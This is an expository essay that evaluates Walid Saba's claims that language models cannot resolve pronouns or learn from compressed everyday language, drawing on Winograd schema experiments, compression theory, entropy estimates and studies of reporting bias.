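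John Searle's view fits the phrase "missing text" least well, because he concluded that understanding ultimately rests on abilities, habits and practices that are not themselves sentences or beliefs. He called these the Background. In his example, "cut" has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", yet someone who uses a knife on the lawn or a mower on the cake has not done what was asked. One could add instructions to prevent such mistakes, but each added sentence can also be misunderstood and needs further sentences to clarify it.

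The regress rules out writing down the whole Background, but not putting any given part of it into words, as in "people cut cakes with knives". If Searle is right, no corpus, encyclopedia or hand-written set of rules contains everything that readers rely on, so his argument counts against Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia as much as against learning from text. A corpus can still record behaviour that depends on the Background. For example, recipes include instructions to slice a cake and gardening books include instructions to mow a lawn, without explanations of why one shouldn't mow a cake or slice a lawn.

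### The guitar in "guitarist"

In Saba's sentence about Dave, the would-be guitarist, "it" refers to something that only another word brings to mind. In 1969 the linguist Paul Postal argued that English grammar forbids this. His example, which Garnham and colleagues quote, was "Max is an orphan and he deeply misses them." Readers can tell that "them" should mean Max's parents, but the sentence sounds wrong. Postal called words "anaphoric islands" because, in his view, a pronoun outside a word cannot refer back to something inside it. He applied this to parts of a word's meaning, such as the parents in "orphan", and to its visible parts. "Hunters of animals tend to like them" is fine, but "Animal hunters tend to like them" is odd if "them" means the animals.

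People often break the supposed rule. Gregory Ward, Richard Sproat and Gail McKoon collected dozens of examples for a 1991 paper, including "Bush supporters would stay home, figuring he'd already won". They argued that grammar permits such pronouns, and that readers can understand them when the referent is accessible, meaning easy to bring to mind at that point. Deer are less accessible when "deer" only modifies another noun, as in "deer hunting", but more accessible when the text is already about hunting.

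McKoon (1991), in *Reading*, reports experiments on both effects. People read a short text about a man called Sam and either hunting or outdoor sports in general. Near the end, the text said he had taken up either "hunting deer" or "deer hunting", and the last sentence said that "they" were exciting to track. In the text about sports, people read the last sentence more slowly after "deer hunting". In the text about hunting, the difference almost disappeared. To check that readers had understood "they", the researchers replaced it with "bears" in some texts. Afterwards, people recognized "deer" as a word from the text faster if they had read "they" instead of "bears", as expected if the pronoun had made them think of deer.

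Readers find a pronoun harder to interpret when only a verb implies what it refers to. Garnham and colleagues asked 32 people whether sentences followed sensibly from what came before. After "Every Sunday he makes sketches by the river", people accepted continuations such as "They are admired by everyone" 88 percent of the time. After "Every Sunday he sketches by the river", they accepted them 63 percent of the time and took about 0.4 seconds longer to do so. When the continuation began with "The sketches" instead of "They", they accepted it about 90 percent of the time in both cases. Readers can therefore easily connect a full noun phrase to something the text has only implied, but a pronoun gives them less information to make that connection.

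In conversation, background knowledge can be enough for a listener to work out who a pronoun refers to. *Pronominal Reference to Inferred Antecedents* quotes the sentence "I went to the post office and he wouldn't sell me any stamps", where "he" is a clerk whom the speaker never introduced. According to the paper, earlier theories, including that of Ward and his colleagues, don't predict when people will use pronouns this way.

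Readers may also leave a pronoun unresolved. McKoon describes experiments in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people mentioned in a text. When people read at a normal speed, about four words a second, the researchers found no sign that readers had settled on either person. People reading for the gist may sometimes not identify the referent, although Clark treated doing so as an obligatory part of comprehension and Saba describes understanding as the recovery of missing text.

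The linguist Zwicky (2015) gives an example very close to Saba's, "I'm a pianist, but I don't own one." He notes that such sentences look odd when linguists quote them alone, but readers who meet them in context usually notice nothing unusual. He also finds it easier to understand "there" as Singapore after "Singaporean" than as Norway after "Norwegian", because "Singaporean" contains the country's name almost unchanged.

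"Guitarist" likewise contains "guitar", and Saba goes on to call the guitar an instrument in the same sentence. He writes that the correct referent is "not even in the data", which is true only if the data consist of whole words. Postal's example of "orphan" would support his claim better, since nothing in the word's spelling points to parents.

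## Why would missing text put the needed probabilities out of reach?

In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018), two researchers at Google, answered Winograd schemas using only language models trained on ordinary text. Later that year, Saba used the sentence about Dave and the guitar to argue that no such method can succeed. In his view, the probabilities it needs are sometimes too similar to separate the right answer from the wrong one, and sometimes don't exist at all.

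### Scoring the trophy and the suitcase

The method puts each candidate in the pronoun's place and compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to the two results. Trinh and Le tried two ways of scoring a candidate. The full score is the probability of the whole new sentence:

Full(the trophy) = P(The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big)

The partial score is the probability of the words after the candidate, given everything up to that point:

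Partial(the trophy) = P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy)

The program computes the same score with "the suitcase" after "because", and chooses whichever candidate scores higher.

A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The two scores for a candidate c are therefore related:

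Full(c) = P(words before c) × P(c | words before c) × Partial(c)

The first factor is the same for both candidates. The second is the probability of the candidate at that point in the sentence, and Trinh and Le traced many of the full score's mistakes to it. "Trophy" is a rare word, so "suitcase" can get the higher full score however the sentence ends. The partial score leaves out the second factor, and it did better on Winograd schemas.

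Trinh and Le's models were recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one in today's chat assistants, and learned from news articles, web pages, Wikipedia passages and old books. The best earlier system had scored 52.8 percent on the 273-question test, barely better than guessing. Their best single model first scored 56.4 percent, and ten models combined scored 61.5 percent. The researchers then selected the 0.1 percent of documents in a web corpus that shared the most word sequences with the test questions, though not with the answers. Most of these documents were stories. Adding four models trained on them raised the combined score to 63.7 percent.

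Saba gives the method's accuracy as 70 percent. That figure comes from an easier test of 60 pronoun questions, on which a combination of five models scored 70.0 percent and the best earlier system scored 66.7 percent.

A gain of a few points on 273 questions can be due to luck. *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) cites a finding that a set of random classifiers has more than a one-in-three chance of producing a score above 55 percent. A single model's score of 56.4 percent therefore means little. But 61.5 percent is 168 right answers, and someone guessing would do that well only about once in 10,000 attempts. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2019, language models further trained on questions of this kind had passed 90 percent.

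### Saba's four objections

Saba has a separate argument that everyday language is too compressed to learn from. His objections to methods like Trinh and Le's are the following, each with a premise and then a conclusion:

1. Words with opposite meanings, such as "big" and "small", occur in the same contexts equally often. So the two versions of the trophy sentence are statistically equivalent, and no statistic can reveal that "it" refers to different things in them.
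2. Replacing "because" with "although" leaves the probabilities about the same but changes what "it" refers to. So the method gives the same answer in both cases and gets one of them wrong.
3. A system that learns from data has no hierarchy of types in which bags and suitcases are both containers. So it has to see every variant of the sentence separately, and there are far too many.
4. A pronoun can refer to something that the text never mentions, such as the guitar. So there is nothing to put in the pronoun's place, and the probability is undefined.

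Saba considers the last of these the most serious.

### Opposite words

Saba claims that opposites are equally frequent in similar contexts and cites Kostić's *The Distributional Asymmetries of English Antonyms in Language Use* (2017), but Kostić found differences. In 450 million words of American English, "big" occurs 207,250 times and "small" 180,231 times, while "good" is about four times as common as "bad". "Hot" and "cold" are almost equally common. Kostić mainly studied the order of opposites in phrases like "big and small", where "big" came first in 443 of 464 cases.

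So the study doesn't support Saba, but it doesn't refute him either, because Trinh and Le's method compares the probability of "big" after one candidate with its probability after the other, rather than comparing "big" with "small". How common "big" is in general affects both probabilities equally.

Some invented numbers show why equal frequency is harmless. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the next word:

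| Words so far | "big" | "small" |
|---|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too | 0.02 | 0.30 |

If the two beginnings are equally common, so are "big" and "small", and both words occur in both contexts. Yet the method gets both questions right, choosing the trophy for "big" and the suitcase for "small". It would fail if "big" and "small" were equally likely within each row. For that to happen, people would have to write that something doesn't fit because it is too small as often as they write that it is too big.

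Levesque and colleagues claimed only that such words appear in similar contexts. In The Gradient, Saba treated the contexts as equal and concluded that "statistics cannot capture (nor even approximate) semantics".

Trinh and Le's scores are evidence against the stronger claim. A model for which "big" and "small" were interchangeable would get one version of each schema right and the other wrong, and so score exactly 50 percent. If a is the share of pairs with both answers right and b the share with both wrong, then:

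accuracy = ½ + (a − b) / 2

An accuracy of 63.7 percent means that a exceeds b by about 27 percentage points. (The number of questions is odd, so they can't all be in pairs.) So in at least a quarter of the schemas, the combined models changed their answer when the word changed and were right both times.

Trinh and Le also looked for the words that had decided each answer. They divided the probability of each word given the right candidate by its probability given the wrong one, and took the two words with the highest ratios. The special word was one of these two in 97 (73 percent) of the 133 correctly answered questions where it follows the pronoun. They saw this as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the part of the sentence after the pronoun is often short. In "is too big", two words picked at random would include "big"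 two times out of three.

There are other reasons to doubt that the models had much common sense. *Back to Square One* (2021) attributes the apparent progress on Winograd schemas to lax scoring, clues left in the questions, and knowledge that leaks in from large training corpora. Levesque and colleagues had warned about such clues. If a race car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, the association between race cars and speed suggests the answer. A model that relies on this association hasn't worked out who overtook whom, but it has still found a statistical difference between "fast" and "slow", which Saba's premise rules out. Likewise, knowledge can leak in from a corpus only if the corpus contains it.

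### "Because" and "although"

Saba considers the probability of "is too big" in the trophy sentence equal or nearly equal to the probabilities that result from changing "because" to "although", "doesn't fit" to "does fit", or "is" to "isn't". Such changes can change what a reader takes "it" to mean. If the trophy doesn't fit although "it" is big, "it" has to be the suitcase. Similarly, in a question from the standard collection of Winograd schemas, "Pete envies Martin because he is very successful", "he" is Martin, but with "although" it is Pete.

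Saba assumes that changing the connective would leave both candidates' scores unchanged, but gives no measurements to support this prediction about how models behave. If it were true, the method would indeed choose the same referent each time. It holds exactly for scores computed from pairs of words, such as mutual information, because the connective plays no part in the calculation. But a language model computes the probability of each word from all the words before it, including "although". The probabilities can therefore change with the connective, and whether they change in the right way depends on what the model has learned.

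Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*, tested this on 17 openly available models. They used made-up words so that the models could not rely on what they had learned about particular things. For example, "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables, while the same sentence with "although" instead of "because" implies that they are not. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 400 sentences with connectives like "because" or "so" and 400 with connectives like "although" or "but", in 12 wordings.

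Thirteen of the 17 models scored at least five points above chance on the sentences with "because" and similar words, but every model scored at about chance on those with "although" and similar words. Rarity doesn't seem to explain this, since the researchers found no significant correlation between how common a connective is in a large corpus and how well the models handled it. Brubaker and colleagues also cite studies of brain activity which found that people take more effort to process connectives like "although".

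These results give Saba some support, but they don't show that the two connectives have the same effect on the models. A model that treated "although" as "because" would give the same answer to both sentences about leafy vegetables. If it was right 70 percent of the time with "because", it would be right 30 percent of the time with "although". Scores near 50 percent suggest that the connective did change the models' answers, though not reliably to the correct one. When "although" or "even though" opened the sentence, models often scored below 50 percent, which is closer to what Saba predicted.

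Brubaker and colleagues then replaced the made-up words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Scores rose, and larger models did better than smaller ones, but "although" remained the hardest connective. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in small models, but Saba's argument depends on a limit that applies to every model that learns from text.

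### Forty million sentences

A system might learn from one sentence that a trophy can be too big for a suitcase. Saba argues that this would teach it nothing about a laptop and a bag unless it had a hierarchy of types in which suitcases and bags are both containers. He estimates in The Gradient that without one, the system would need to see about 40 million variations to resolve the pronoun in sentences like this. In his paper on the Winograd schema, the figure is "hundreds of millions of examples". He doesn't show the calculation in either place, but a thousand objects, a thousand containers and forty combinations of adjective, connective and verb would make 40 million sentences.

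For a system that only counts sentences, this objection is right. A count for trophies and suitcases contains no information about laptops and bags.

Language models store what they learn differently. In Trinh and Le's word-level models, each of 800,000 words has a list of 1,024 numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, along with the rest of the network, to make the actual next word in the corpus more probable. Suppose the corpus contains sentences about laptops, vases and books that were too big for a bag, a box or a drawer. The network doesn't have to learn each case separately if the lists for "laptop", "vase" and "book" share a feature that it can use to raise the probability of "big". The list for "trophy" may come to share this feature through different sentences, in which people lift trophies, drop them or put them on shelves. The network will then raise the probability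 of "big" for trophies too, even if nobody has ever written about one that didn't fit in a suitcase.

Saba anticipates this reply, arguing that these lists reflect which words occur together, not which things belong to the same type. In GloVe, a widely used set of such lists, "winner" is very close to "trophy", but people don't expect a winner to fit in a suitcase. This would be a problem for a program that just replaced "trophy" with its nearest neighbor. But a list of 1,024 numbers can resemble others in more than one way. "Trophy" can resemble "winner" in the numbers that help predict words about competitions, and "vase" in those that help predict words about size and weight. The network can rely on different numbers in different sentences.

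The size of the training corpora also suggests that the models generalized. Trinh and Le's web-text models did better than guessing after training on about 10 billion words, or perhaps 500 million sentences on all subjects. If each of the roughly 136 schemas in the test had required 40 million examples, the models would have needed more than 5 billion sentences relevant to the schemas alone.

The models might still have seen some of the test sentences. Trinh and Le compared the documents in the web corpus with the test questions, and the closest match scored only 0.083 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But this score measures the overlap between a whole document and the questions, so a long document containing one test sentence would score low. They also found and removed a document in the same corpus that contained some of the questions from their other pronoun test.

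Made-up words provide a cleaner check, because a model can't have seen many sentences about feps and blickets. In one of Brubaker and colleagues' examples, someone finds "feps such as blickets" awful, which implies that blickets are a type of fep. Most of the models were at chance on such questions. Some of the larger ones did better, and one with extra training on step-by-step reasoning got 82 percent right. That model could work out from a single sentence that one unfamiliar thing was a type of another, without anyone building a hierarchy into it.

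But model size made a clear difference with real words and not with made-up ones. Larger models may therefore do better partly because they have learned more about particular things, which is closer to Saba's picture of a system that memorizes. Saba (2024) makes a different complaint in *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'*. He credits large language models with "relative success" but holds that we can learn nothing from them about how language works, because their knowledge lies in millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. Even if he is right, a system can resolve a pronoun correctly without anyone being able to explain how.

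### The probability of a guitar

In Saba's remaining example, Dave "wants to be a guitarist, because he thinks it is a great sounding instrument". Trinh and Le's method needs a list of candidates for "it", and a Winograd schema always supplies two. Dave's sentence offers only Dave, everyone, the school and a guitarist, but "it" refers to the guitar, which is never mentioned. In his paper on the Winograd schema, Saba predicts that a statistical method would confidently choose the wrong candidate, as it would have to if it could choose only from this list. In his commentary on Trinh and Le, he instead calls the probabilities "undefined", which is a different problem and depends on how one calculates them.

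One way is to count. To estimate the probability of a word w after some earlier words h, a program can divide the number of times they occur together by the number of times h occurs:

P(w | h) = count(h followed by w) / count(h)

Probably nobody wrote the first part of Dave's sentence before Saba did, so both counts would be zero and their ratio undefined. The same is true of almost any long sentence, whether or not it mentions what its pronoun refers to. If this made the probabilities impossible to estimate for Dave's sentence, it would also make them impossible to estimate for an ordinary sentence about a laptop and a bag.

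A language model avoids the problem by computing a score z for every word in its vocabulary and converting the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(w | h) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v)

The sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. The exponential function is always positive, so each of the 800,000 words in Trinh and Le's models has a nonzero probability after any sequence of words. A program can therefore replace "it" with "the guitar" in Dave's sentence and compute the probability of the result.

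A program also needs a way to arrive at "the guitar". It could try every noun in the vocabulary, but the partial score would then be a poor guide, because "is a great sounding instrument" is about as likely to follow "the violin" as "the guitar". The two differ in how probable each is after the words about Dave wanting to be a guitarist. The partial score leaves out that probability, so the program would have to put it back and find some other way to correct for rare words. Trinh and Le had no need to try this on Winograd schemas. With a modern chat assistant, a user can ask what "it" refers to.

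Softmax gives some probability even to "the omelet is a great sounding instrument", so a useful model must give the guitar a higher probability than the violin or the omelet. Whether it does depends on the corpus. The facts a reader needs about guitarists and guitars are unstated in the sentence but common in the corpus. Biographies, concert reviews and advertisements for music lessons regularly mention guitarists and guitars together, and many make clear who plays what. Half of the 14 models in Trinh and Le's largest combination also took in words letter by letter, so their input included the word "guitar" as soon as they reached "guitarist".

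Saba writes, "You cannot model what is not there", but the guitar is missing only from the sentence. *An interesting formal argument* (2021), a blog post published two days after his essay in The Gradient, makes a similar reply, though its author sympathizes with him. The post leaves open whether a model trained on the corpus has the missing information "in a usable form".

### Facts that leave no trace

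A narrower version of Saba's argument does hold, for any method of learning from text, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Let K be a fact that a reader needs in order to resolve some pronoun, and let T be the whole corpus. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that K is true, once someone has taken account of the corpus, are:

P(K | T) / P(not K | T) = [P(T | K) / P(T | not K)] × [P(K) / P(not K)]

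The first factor on the right compares how likely people were to write this text if K is true with how likely they were to write it if K is false. If they would have written the same things either way, the factor is 1 and the corpus provides no evidence about K. The argument can then run as follows:

1. To resolve a certain pronoun, a system has to know whether K is true.
2. K is unstated in the corpus, and people would have written the same text if it were false.
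3. So a system that learns only from this corpus can't resolve the pronoun, unless it guesses or its designers built in the answer.

The second premise is much stronger than the claim that nobody has written K down, and Saba's own examples don't satisfy it. If guitarists played the drums, people would write different things about guitarists. If large objects fit easily into small containers, nobody would complain that a parcel was too big for the letterbox. Even Bar-Hillel's playpen example doesn't satisfy the premise, because if playpens were smaller than toy boxes, parents wouldn't write about putting their children in playpens.

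## Is everyday language too compressed to be learned from?

Saba's other argument doesn't depend on the probabilities of particular sentences. It borrows a result from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a limited number of examples is enough to learn a rule. In his paper on the Winograd schema, Saba argues roughly as follows:

1. A system can learn from data only if the data can be compressed.
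2. Speakers leave out what their hearers already know, so ordinary language is "already highly (and optimally!) compressed".
3. Nothing can compress it any further.
4. So no system can learn ordinary language from data.

In The Gradient he presents a "formal proof" with a different conclusion. He argues that learning is compression and understanding a sentence means uncompressing it, so the two contradict each other. The earlier version would make learning from text impossible, while the later one would let a system learn something, but nothing that would help it understand.

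### Keeping two examples out of a thousand

For the link between learning and compression, Saba cites David, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016), in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression*. They work with sample compression schemes, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986. As Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, describe it, a scheme of size *k* lets one keep only *k* examples from any list of labelled examples and still recover the labels of all the others. It has two parts:

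- A selection map takes the whole list and returns a few examples from it, sometimes with a short string of extra bits.
- A reconstruction map takes those few examples and returns a rule for labelling, which must give the right label to every example in the original list.

Suppose a system has to learn which parcels fit through a letterbox, and that this depends only on how thick they are.

| Thickness in millimeters | 8 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 40 | 66 |
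|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it fit? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The selection map keeps the thickest parcel that fits (22) and the thinnest that doesn't (31). The reconstruction map sets the limit halfway between them, at 26.5, and this rule labels all six parcels correctly. Two parcels would still be enough for a list of a thousand.

A scheme like this is evidence of learning because the rule comes from two parcels but is right about the other 998, which serve as a test of it. David and colleagues give a guarantee. If a scheme keeps *k* of *m* randomly drawn examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule's error rate on new examples is no higher than:

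50 × [k log(m/k) + k + log(1/δ)] / m

With two parcels kept out of a million, this comes to about 0.2 percent at 95 percent confidence. The converse also holds when every answer is either right or wrong. If a system can learn a type of rule at all, some scheme keeps only about log *m* examples.

But the theorem requires only the relation between the examples and their labels to be compressible, not the examples themselves. If someone measured each parcel to twenty decimal places, most of those digits would be effectively random, so no program could shorten the list of thicknesses by much, yet two parcels would still determine every label. In Saba's case, the examples might be sentences and the labels the correct antecedents of their pronouns. To use the theorem, he would have to show that no small set of sentences with their antecedents is enough to recover the antecedents in the rest, but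 he argues only that the sentences leave a lot out.

In a footnote, Saba exempts tasks such as spam filtering, for which he accepts that text can "in theory, be compressed". An email contains the same letters whether a program filters it or tries to understand it, so the exemption makes sense only if he means that the relation between emails and labels can be compressed. He gives no separate argument that the relation between sentences and their meanings is different.

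David and colleagues point out that the equivalence also has exceptions. Estimating the average of a list of numbers between 0 and 1 is easy to learn, but they prove that no scheme of at most half the list's size can always recover the exact average. The equivalence holds again if the reconstruction is allowed a small error. Language models are probably closer to this case, since they learn probabilities rather than right-or-wrong labels.

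### A question the axioms leave open

Saba also cites a 2019 paper by Shai Ben-David and colleagues that attracted attention for linking machine learning to the foundations of mathematics. *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (Hart, 2019) explains the result. The problem is to choose the advertisement that will interest the most visitors to a website after seeing only a sample of those visitors. In the abstract version, visitors are points on the line between 0 and 1, and the learner must choose a finite set of points that captures nearly as much of the probability as possible.

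Ben-David and colleagues proved that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute that a learner can do this. The answer depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the number of whole numbers and the number of points on a line, which the axioms do not settle. Their proof uses compression, since a learner for this problem exists only if some method can drop at least one point from a sample and still reconstruct a finite set containing the whole sample.

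Hart doubts that the problem is undecidable in any practical sense. He shows that no reasonably well-behaved (Borel measurable) function solves it, and concludes that this kind of learning is impossible. He also points out that the difficulty comes from using the whole real line. With whole numbers, one can keep the largest number in the sample and reconstruct every number up to it. Sentences are like whole numbers in this respect, because each is a finite string of characters and one could list them all by length and then alphabetically. The result therefore has no bearing on whether a system can learn language.

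### Three things called compression

Saba's argument uses "compressed" for different things:

| | What remains | What someone can rebuild from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample compression | A few labelled examples | The labels of all the other examples |
| Compressing a file | A shorter string of bits | The same text, letter for letter |
| Leaving things unsaid | The words of the sentence | What the speaker meant, given the right background knowledge |

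Saba's argument works only if "compression" means the same thing in all three of its steps, and it doesn't. The claim that learning requires compression is about labelled examples, while the claim that language is already compressed is about what speakers leave unsaid. The step between them, that language can't be compressed further, would be true of a perfectly compressed file.

Leaving things out of a text doesn't make it incompressible. A couple might leave each other notes on the fridge such as "usual, plus eggs". Each note is about as short as it could be for someone who knows what they usually buy, but a year of these notes would be extremely repetitive, and an ordinary file compressor would shrink them to very little. It could do so without any information about what "usual" means, which is a fair point in Saba's favor.

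### How predictable is English?

If language were perfectly compressed, as a file can be, Saba would be right that nothing could learn it. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) explains that such text would look exactly like random noise. In that study, language models trained on strongly compressed text did no better than chance at predicting what came next. This isn't clean evidence for his claim, because the same thing happened when the compressor used only the overall frequency of each symbol and left most of the patterns of English unused. The models apparently couldn't learn to undo the coding itself.

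Ordinary text is far more predictable than a random string of characters. Claude Shannon measured this in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by having people guess a text one letter at a time. In one passage, a reader guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly on the first try. In another test, someone who could see the previous 100 characters was right on the first try in 80 cases out of 100. From these guesses, Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. A random string drawn from 26 letters and a space carries about 4.75, so roughly three quarters of English text is redundant. According to Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996), Cover and King asked people in 1978 to bet on the next letter instead, and got an upper estimate of 1.25 bits per character from the same text.

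Language models can now predict text, and their predictions can be used to compress it. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia in short chunks. It reduced the text to 8.3 percent of its original size, or about 0.66 bits per character. The common program gzip, working on the whole file, reduced it to 32.3 percent.

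The comparison flatters Chinchilla. Its training data included Wikipedia, so it may have seen some of these pages before, and if the model has to be sent along with the compressed file, the total is 140 times the size of the original. Much of what makes the file so short is therefore in the model, much as what makes a remark short is in the hearer's head. But a compressor doesn't need outside knowledge to do well. Delétang and colleagues also trained a tiny network, with 3.2 million parameters, on the first tenth of the same file. It compressed the whole file to 17.7 percent, including the size of the network. *StateSMix* (2026) gives a figure of 1.17 bits per byte, or just under 15 percent, for the program CMIX on that first tenth. (These files include Wikipedia's formatting codes, which are probably easier to predict than prose.)

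*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested how well four models predict web pages when given different amounts of preceding text. With 100 preceding characters, the results were within Shannon's range. Predictions kept improving up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off. Poetry was harder to predict, and there the improvement did seem to stop. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) also found a figure consistent with about one bit per character, for 925 stories from Reddit, and reports that children's stories are more predictable than other fiction.

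All of this is writing, whereas Saba's claim is about "ordinary spoken language". Transcribed conversation may be less predictable than writing, but the systems he criticizes learn largely from writing.

He could also reply that the redundancy is in spelling and grammar, and that knowing that U follows Q doesn't help a reader interpret a pronoun. That is surely true of much of the redundancy, but spelling can't explain why text from thousands of characters earlier still helps predict what comes next. Scheibner and colleagues also found that as models see more of a text, they become almost certain of a growing share of the next words, and saw no sign that local rules of spelling or grammar produce this certainty.

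Background knowledge also reduces the number of bits needed to encode text. In the invented example from the previous section, the model gave "big" a probability of 0.30 and "small" 0.02 after "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too". A model with no information about containers might give each word 0.16. When the next word is one of these two, the first model would need about two thirds of a bit less on average to encode it, so training that rewards shorter codes also rewards learning about containers.

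### The same model in both directions

A language model can compress text by a method called arithmetic coding. Suppose that after "The beer was", a model gives "warm" a probability of ½, and "cold" and "flat" ¼ each. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in these proportions, so "warm" gets 0 to 0.5, "cold" gets 0.5 to 0.75, and "flat" gets 0.75 to 1. If the next word is "cold", the sender divides the interval from 0.5 to 0.75 in the same way among the words that could follow "The beer was cold", and repeats this for each word until the text ends. The sender then transmits a binary number from the final interval.

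A word with probability *p* adds about −log₂ *p* bits to the message, so "warm" adds one bit if its probability is 1/2, and "cold" adds two if its probability is 1/4. Delétang and colleagues point out that developers minimize this total when they train a language model, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

The receiver needs the same model so that it can divide the line in the same way, find the stretch that contains the number, and read off the words one by one. Shannon had already imagined this with people. If he replaced every letter that a person guessed correctly with a dash, an identical twin who made the same guesses could restore the original text.

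The receiver can also produce text that nobody sent. Given the start of a sentence and a string of random bits, it decodes the bits into a likely continuation, which is essentially what a chat assistant does when it answers a prompt. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) comes closer to Saba's picture of conversation. It describes an interactive method that preserves the content of a model's answer but not its exact wording, and can sometimes convey the answer in fewer than 10 bits. Ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities, so nearly everything in the answer has to come from information already stored in the receiving model.

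Learning and "uncompressing" are therefore compatible. Compressing and decompressing are opposite operations, but both use the model, which a system acquires by learning.

This doesn't show that a system which decompresses text understands it. A decompressor that restores "John enjoyed the book" returns the sentence with "reading" still missing. To supply that word, for instance when asked what John did with the book, a model must have learned what people usually do with books, and the theory of compression doesn't establish whether it has.

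### Bits that no text can supply

Saba is right that some information can't be recovered from text, however good the model. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* contrasts a standard legal notice, which is easy to predict, with a product's serial number, which isn't. Similarly, a letter that begins "As I write, it is" might continue with "raining" or "sunny". If both are equally likely, a reader needs one bit of information to know which, while someone looking out of the writer's window needs almost none.

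Piantadosi and colleagues described this kind of saving from context, but here the context lies outside the text. However many other letters it has read, a model that has only the text can't save that bit unless one of them mentions the weather that afternoon.

Most of Saba's examples depend on general facts rather than the details of a particular situation. Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character doesn't separate the two. It also includes the writer's free choice of words, which even someone in the same situation couldn't predict.

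## How far does what people write differ from how the world is?

If people mostly leave out what everyone knows, a system that learned about the world by counting what they write would get a distorted picture of it. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen or hold in the world and how often people write about them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) set out to show that this gap exists. They were addressing researchers who built programs to collect general knowledge from text and usually assumed that claims that appeared more often were more likely to be true.

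### Murders and breaths

Gordon and Van Durme used Google's counts of short word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They also used KNEXT, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "a person may have eyes". KNEXT had collected 73 million different claims from newspapers, books, Wikipedia and blogs.

| | Count in web text | Times KNEXT learned it about people |
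|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
| Spleen | 47,216 | 1,568 |
| Murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| Breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| Was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| Was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

Nearly everyone has a spleen, but phrases like "her eyes" are about 390 times as common as phrases like "her spleen". "Murdered" is almost four times as common as "breathed", and more common than "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" combined. In KNEXT's results, breathing is more common than murder, partly because KNEXT discards any mention of murder that doesn't say who the victim was. The web count for "was late" presumably includes remarks like "it was late", which aren't about punctuality, but the gap between being late and being on time is even wider in KNEXT's results, which cover only claims about people.

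For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with official figures for travel in the United States in 2006. The last column gives the number of mentions per crash.

| | Crashes | Miles traveled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

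The ratios are rough, since web pages also discuss crashes from other years and countries. Still, motorcycles crashed over a thousand times as often as planes, but someone who judged by mentions alone would think planes crash more than twice as often as motorcycles. People also write "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

Repetition was also a poor guide to quality. In an earlier evaluation of 480 KNEXT claims, judges preferred claims the program had found at least twice to those it had found once, but further repetitions made little difference. Writing the knowledge by hand does not avoid the problem either. Cyc, a large hand-built database of common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it contained from that time were famous.

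These counts show that text distorts frequencies, a weaker claim than Saba's. A system that learned from this web text might badly misjudge how often people breathe, but 725,034 uses of "breathed" would give it plenty of evidence that they do.

### What goes unreported

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to Grice's maxim of quantity and to a second pressure, which is that people like to be interesting. They offer five hypotheses:

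1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of what they say. They mention a man with one leg, but seldom a man with two.
2. The more people care about something, the more likely they are to mention it, even if it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed and say little about chipmunks.
3. People rarely mention trivial things, even unusual ones, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep.
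4. The bias varies by genre. Sports pages give sport far more space than crime.
5. People never state some of the basic knowledge that readers need in order to understand text.

How common a trait is and how readily people mention it can have opposite effects on how often it appears in text. Brown hair is very common, but people often mention hair color anyway when describing someone they have met, so "brown hair" still occurs more often in the web text than "red hair" (594,997 times against 382,989). Red hair is far rarer in life than those counts suggest.

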